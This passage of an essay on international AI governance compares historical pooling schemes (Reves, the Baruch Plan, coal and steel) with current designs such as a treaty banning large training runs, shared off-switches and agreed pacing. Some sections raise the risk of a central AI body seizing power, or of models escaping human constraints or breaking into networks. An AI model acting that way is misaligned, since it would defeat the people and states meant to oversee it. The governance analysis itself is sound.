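A global scheme would take the most control from the states that now have the most. The United States would give up a lead it can partly direct, while a country without frontier laboratories would give up little control. But a weak country would gain a lasting say only if it could restrain the new central body, and several current designs give it few ways to do so. The idea that states gain control by pooling decisions none can settle alone is much older than advanced AI. Its first advocates were thinking about war and the atomic bomb.

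### Emery Reves on sovereignty and war

In *The Anatomy of Peace* (1945), the Hungarian-born writer Emery Reves traced all wars to unregulated contact between sovereign groups. As *Weltföderation durch Frieden* (Mazurek, 2008) summarises his argument, such wars stop only when the groups transfer their sovereign power to a larger unit above them, and the process can then begin again at a higher level. In *Address given by Emery Reves (Luxembourg, 5 September 1948)*, he pointed out that the unification of Germany and Italy had led the citizens of Munich and Florence into a different kind of war instead of bringing them peace.

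Reves thought the nation-state had failed by its own standard because it could no longer guarantee its citizens' safety. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 fits his argument. Only Congress could declare war for the United States, but commanders in Tokyo had already made the decision that brought Americans into the war.

He proposed dividing sovereignty according to the size of the problem. Local governments would handle local matters, national governments national ones, and a world government the matters that no nation could settle alone. He denied that this meant surrendering sovereignty, because he thought it belonged to the people, who would gain by delegating some of it to a body able to protect them. He told the French journal Fédération (1947) that the French and Germans hated each other and fought. Swiss people from different language groups might not like each other much,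 he said, but they did not fight, because they had institutions for settling their differences.

Reves believed treaties could not do this because they freeze the balance of power at the moment of signing and then break when it shifts. He dismissed the United Nations Charter as one more treaty between sovereign states. After the bombing of Hiroshima, he added a postscript saying he wanted a world government to control atomic research and production as well. He rejected gradual steps towards it, writing, "World government is the first step."

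In *The Scapegoat* (1947), a review in The Spectator, Goronwy Rees identified the weak point in Reves's case for world federation. Rees observed that Monaco was sovereign but threatened nobody, and that only two of some seventy sovereign states endangered world peace. He called unlimited sovereignty a legal fiction unless a state has the resources and power to match, and thought Reves had analysed the fiction instead of the power. He was also alarmed that Reves would accept a war with the Soviet Union, as long as it was a "civil war" fought for world federation.

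Rees's objection changes who has to join a scheme. If danger comes from effective control rather than legal status, an agreement among the few states that can build the weapon matters far more than a universal federation. Those states also have the most to lose by joining. Reves offered little help with this problem. Mazurek notes that he did not explain how voters would choose the world government's members or how many there would be. By 1948 Reves had concluded that federalists would have to win over tens of millions of people before they could impose anything on national governments.

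### The Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

American officials proposed a narrower version of pooling in 1946. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired a committee on the control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led its board of advisers, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential member. Their report called for an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium, starting at the mines, and run every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Nations could keep safer activities such as medical research.

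The advisers chose ownership because they did not trust inspection. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) reports that they unanimously concluded that a system relying on inspection and police methods offered "no prospect of security". The same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended while rival governments disputed each finding. If the Authority alone could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

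Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had appointed to present the plan, changed it before taking it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and discuss controls afterwards, with the veto intact. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

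Both sides would have had to make real concessions. Stalin would have had to stop his own bomb project and admit foreigners to Soviet mines and factories, under a body in which America's allies had most of the votes. Until the last stage he would also have depended on the goodwill of the only country with a bomb. The Americans would have had to give up their monopoly to an untried institution while the Soviet Union kept most of its territory closed to outsiders. Better drafting probably could not have produced an agreement, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme.

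The Americans also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Truman insisted that the Soviets would "never" build a bomb, although Oppenheimer told him that they soon would. They tested one in August 1949. A country that overestimates how long its lead will last will also overestimate what it gives up by sharing control, and so will ask too much in return.

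Albert Einstein, who admired Reves's book, said during the debate over the Baruch Plan that nobody could abolish a single weapon while war remained, according to Social Europe's *Kant, Einstein and ‘perpetual peace’*. Later treaties on chemical weapons and intermediate-range missiles suggest he was too pessimistic, at least about weapons that states could do without.

### John Herz changes his mind

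In "Rise and Demise of the Territorial State" (1957), John Herz, who had named the security dilemma seven years earlier, used history to explain why the state might be finished. He argued that people obey whichever political unit can protect them. Medieval lords could shelter people behind castle walls until gunpowder brought the walls down. Larger territorial states then protected them with armies and fortified borders, which Herz called a "hard shell". Blockade, propaganda and bombers had already weakened this shell, and nuclear missiles could pass straight over it, so no state could any longer protect its people from an enemy determined to destroy them.

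He largely withdrew the prediction in 1968, in "The Territorial State Revisited". Dozens of new states had come out of the European empires, and their people valued their statehood highly. States could no longer block an attack, but they had found another way to deter one, and the nuclear powers had become reluctant to use their most destructive weapons. Borders therefore still gave a good deal of protection.

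*World Government*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sorts objections to a world government into three kinds: that it is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Herz's retreat is good evidence that it is unnecessary. The great powers have not fought a third world war in the eight decades since Reves wrote, although none gave up sovereignty over its weapons. Reves's claim that war must follow wherever sovereign states meet was too strong.

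However, deterrence may work poorly for AI. It works against a government that wants to survive and whose attack others can trace. It would not stop a laboratory from accidentally losing control of its own system, which is the danger that most worries advocates of an international halt.

### The Wimbledon judgment

A government can reject a scheme by arguing that any binding limit violates its sovereignty. An international court dealt with that objection in 1923. In 1921, Germany had refused to let a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, through the Kiel Canal with munitions for Poland, which was technically still at war with Soviet Russia. Germany said that letting the ship pass would breach German neutrality. But in the Treaty of Versailles, it had agreed to keep the canal open to ships of all nations at peace with Germany.

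The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany. The judges agreed that the treaty restricted how Germany could use its sovereign rights, but rejected the claim that Germany had abandoned its sovereignty by signing it. They held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". On this view, a country that agrees to limit AI training is using its sovereign authority, just as it would be if it signed a trade treaty.

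The case also shows that this settles little about effective control. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war, under threat of invasion. Its signature was legally valid, but it had hardly chosen the terms. A small country that joins an AI scheme because it would otherwise get no chips would be in a similar, though milder, position.

### Four designs for controlling advanced AI

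The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett's employer. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 before starting them. Within 120 days, they would move into declared sites every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor those sites and could pause a permitted run that looked dangerous.

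An international monopoly would resemble the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. States would give a joint body control of some essential input, most likely advanced chips, so that nobody else could build the most powerful AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this would need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty limiting what states could train. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a national training run was permitted, because no state would have the means to carry out a forbidden one.

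Multi-sovereign deterrence combines such a body with the threat of sabotage described earlier. One organisation would hold most frontier computing power at a few remote sites and develop AI there. Its members would keep their own means of stopping it, including remote off-switches that a minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could trigger. As a last resort, a state with missiles could destroy a site without waiting for a vote.

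The proposals from AI companies and their staff in 2026 are much more modest. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Amodei set out legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would put evaluators inside laboratories, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed later that month that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

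| | MIRI-linked treaty | International monopoly | Multi-sovereign deterrence | Agreed pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a state gives up | Frontier training and private control of large clusters | Independent access to a key input, such as advanced chips | Most of its frontier compute | Little, beyond some speed |
| What it gains | Limits on every other member | A share in one joint programme | A share in the programme and a means of stopping it | More control over its own companies |
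| Who inspects | The agency, with help from members' spy satellites and informants | The joint body, mainly by tracking chips | The joint body and its members | Evaluators in laboratories and outside testers |
| Who can halt work | The agency, or a member acting alone in an emergency | The joint body, or any holder of a required key | The joint body, a minority of members, or one armed state | The national government, or the companies themselves |
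| Who votes | A 15-member council, by majority on most matters | Not settled | Members, with higher thresholds for harsher measures | Nobody internationally |
| How a state leaves | A year's notice, after giving up its large clusters | Not settled | It could go, but others could still disable its hardware | It repeals the law |

Agreed pacing is a weak test of the conclusion about pooling because it would give no state a say over a foreign rival. It would strengthen a government's control over domestic companies, though the US government already has a good deal of that control. It might still make a deeper agreement easier to reach, since evaluators already working inside American laboratories could give a foreign government more reason to believe American promises.

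### Voting, force and withdrawal in the draft treaty

The MIRI-linked draft shows how much control a strict scheme would take from nations. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on the agency's council, but no veto. Ten other members would serve two-year terms. The United States and China would have two of the 15 votes, so they could not block a decision even by voting together.

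Some decisions would need fewer votes than that suggests. The agency's director-general could tighten the training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, and the council would then have 30 days to confirm the change by a majority of those present and voting. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and all voted, six could set a limit binding every laboratory in the treaty's territory. The treaty's main text would be far harder to change, since a single member could block an amendment.

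The draft would also allow any member with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence to take "protective actions", such as sabotage, the seizure of chips or military strikes, even if that state had not signed. The member should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but it would not need the council's permission to act, and the council would review the action only afterwards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper version of the draft, says the terms are stricter than those of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty because the world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to a few more countries, whereas nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

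The legal basis for this is weak. A treaty does not normally bind a state that has not joined it, and the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, but a data centre is not an armed attack. The drafters acknowledge that they are not experts in international law and offer the text as an illustration. In practice the rule would also favour powerful states, because the United States could bomb a data centre in a small country far more easily than a small country could bomb one in Texas.

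A government that joined would keep its legal right to leave but lose nearly all the practical benefit of using it. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it would still be open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The drafters wanted these terms because of cases like North Korea, which left the nuclear treaty in 2003, kept its reactor and tested a bomb three years later. But for the United States, leaving would mean giving up most of the world's AI computing power.

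### What the leading states would lose

A rough calculation shows why leaders and dependent states face different bargains. Suppose a government cares equally about AI development in its own country and in the rest of the world. Let c be the share of its own country's development that it effectively controls, and assume it controls none of the rest. Let s be its share of influence over a joint decision that covers both. Joining increases its total control when

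2s > c

A leader with a c of 0.8 would need more than 40 per cent of the influence over joint decisions, but one vote in 15 would give it only about 7 per cent. A dependent state with a c of 0.05 would need only 2.5 per cent, so the same vote would be a large gain. These numbers are invented, and votes understate the influence of a country that pays much of the budget and makes the chips, but the scheme would still clearly favour dependent states over leaders.

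An advocate of pooling can answer that the leader's c is lower than it looks. If fear of China forces most American decisions, as premise 4 holds, the US government may control only a fifth of what happens at home, and 10 per cent of the influence would be enough. For the leaders, the case for pooling therefore depends heavily on premise 4. That premise is one of the weaker ones, because a government whose decisions were forced by the race would not have chosen to sell its rival 272,000 AI chips.

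History is discouraging too. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons when they already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts judged nuclear weapons so much more effective that biological ones would add a "negligible" deterrent. The United States accepted a limit on missile defences when they hardly worked, and left the treaty once they looked more promising. The Washington Naval Treaty fits this pattern least well, because it limited battleships, the most powerful warships of their day. But it limited their number and size without stopping research, and its members could still build aircraft and submarines.

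Leaders may accept a global scheme more readily if it gives them a veto rather than just a vote. Researchers are exploring ways to make a large training run impossible unless several parties supply digital keys. If the United States and China each held a key, each would give up the power to go ahead alone and gain the power to stop the other. That could be a good exchange for a government that mainly fears a rival's breakthrough, but it would be a bad one for a government that expects to make the breakthrough first.

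Agreement is also easier to reach before one country has pulled far ahead, because a clear leader will want compensation that nobody can offer. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so neither country has an unassailable lead, though American leaders may expect to get one.

### Coal, steel and pooled control

The best evidence for the pooling conclusion comes from western Europe. In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority. In a declaration that Mazurek quotes, he said this would make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Two years later, six states set up the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive could fine companies and make decisions binding on them.

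West Germany gave up less control than it seemed to, because the wartime Allies were already supervising the output of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. The European Coal and Steel Community replaced their controls with rules that Germany helped to make. France gained a lasting say over German steel, which it could not have kept by occupation. Both countries had more effective control over the Ruhr's output than before.

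The Community's members remained separate states, and their governments also kept its executive in check. When coal piled up unsold in 1959, the executive asked for emergency powers to limit production, and the member states' ministers refused.

The European Coal and Steel Community started in unusually good conditions. Its six members were friendly democracies under American military protection, and coal and steel were well-understood industries whose output was easy to measure. The United States and China are armed rivals, and neither has a stronger ally to protect it if a joint body fails.

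### Keeping control of a central body

An organisation that holds the world's most capable AI could itself become the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it could seize power for itself, or that a state or group of states could capture it and shut the others out. They suggest that it might be safe if it lacked armed forces, just as an atomic research agency would have no missiles to deliver a bomb. This is less reassuring for AI, because a sufficiently capable model can break into computer networks without an army, and the people who run it might be the first to know what it can do.

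Capture can also happen slowly and legally. States usually design an institution to match the balance of power at the time, and its rules outlast that balance. The permanent members of the Security Council are still the victors of 1945. At the International Monetary Fund, the most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States has more than 16 per cent, so it alone can block them.

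Several designs try to give members a physical means of stopping the programme. A joint data centre could be built somewhere exposed, so that any major power could destroy it with conventional weapons. The off-switches of multi-sovereign deterrence would give more members the power to stop the programme, but making that power easy to use would also make it easy to misuse. If 30 per cent of the members could halt the programme, a great power with enough loyal allies could stop it whenever it wanted a concession on something else. Raising the threshold would reduce the blackmail but make it harder to stop a body that had gone wrong.

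A country's promise not to abuse far superior AI would be hard to trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade rivals that it would not use such AI to destroy them. One difficulty is that a penalty that looks heavy today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Another is that the people in charge may change, or may come to want different things once nobody can resist them. Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more believable if rivals are unsure that such dominance is possible at all, and they look for steps that would make abuse physically difficult, not just subject to penalties. A joint agency would face the same two difficulties with its own members, so its founders would have to build in limits before it became powerful.

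### What small states could expect

Countries that depend on foreign AI have the strongest reason to want a global scheme, because an American official or a company can already cut off their access. The MIRI-linked draft would give each member one vote in an assembly that elects the council and approves the budget, which is more say than these countries have now.

But the council would take the urgent decisions, and most countries would rarely sit on it. If every UN member joined and the 188 without permanent seats took equal turns, each would serve for two years in about every 38. On average, each would hold about 0.4 per cent of the council's votes over that time, well under the 2.5 per cent that the dependent state needed in the calculation above. Regional groups could share a seat or agree a common position, but this would help only if their members wanted the same things.

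A small state could also lose the protection of having several suppliers. When the US government withdrew Fable 5, users abroad could switch to a Chinese open-weight model within a day. Under an international monopoly there might be no rival product. The central body could then demand more from a dependent country than Washington or Beijing can today, because the country's only alternatives would be an ageing model or none. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states in the Global South to hesitate to trust richer countries with such power.

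Guarantees could make the bargain fairer. The non-proliferation treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear energy, and an AI scheme could similarly promise access to approved models. That promise would mean little to small states if the body could easily withdraw access, so they would need safeguards such as copies of the models on their own territory, or a rule that only a large majority could suspend a country's access. The Netherlands could insist on such terms because it makes lithography machines, but most countries lack the leverage to do so alone.

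### The American position

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. He said a better future lay in the "independence and sovereignty of nations". At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he repeated the rejection and encouraged other governments to seek sovereignty by adopting the best available technology, which American companies were eager to sell them. Four months later, the Commerce Department showed how dependent those buyers would be.

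In the same month as the summit, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against it. The American delegate called the panel an overreach, although it can only publish assessments and has no power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

Washington has backed at least one kind of international verification. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He proposed using AI to check other countries' compliance and did not propose letting them check American AI. His officials have since taken much firmer control of frontier models at home, but through national tools such as export law, which they can use without asking other countries.

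### The Chinese position

China's government supports global governance of AI in principle, but with national sovereignty at its centre. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published an action plan that gave the United Nations the leading role and called for respect for national sovereignty. Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Chinese officials present the organization largely as a way to share technology with developing countries and prevent a few states from monopolising it. Their proposal does not include an offer to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

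Chinese warnings about the danger have become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but the journal's editors are careful about what they publish on such a subject.

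Although China and the United States vote differently at the UN, each wants rules that restrain the other, and neither has offered outsiders a veto over its own laboratories. China prefers a forum that gives every country an equal voice, which constrains Beijing little as long as the forum cannot enforce anything. The United States avoids such forums and keeps its freedom to act through chips and export licences.

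Direct talks have produced only a narrow result. American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to admit inspectors or give up chips, and each would have wanted to keep that decision under human control anyway. But the statement gave each a public assurance about the other, which is the smallest form of the exchange that pooling sovereignty requires.
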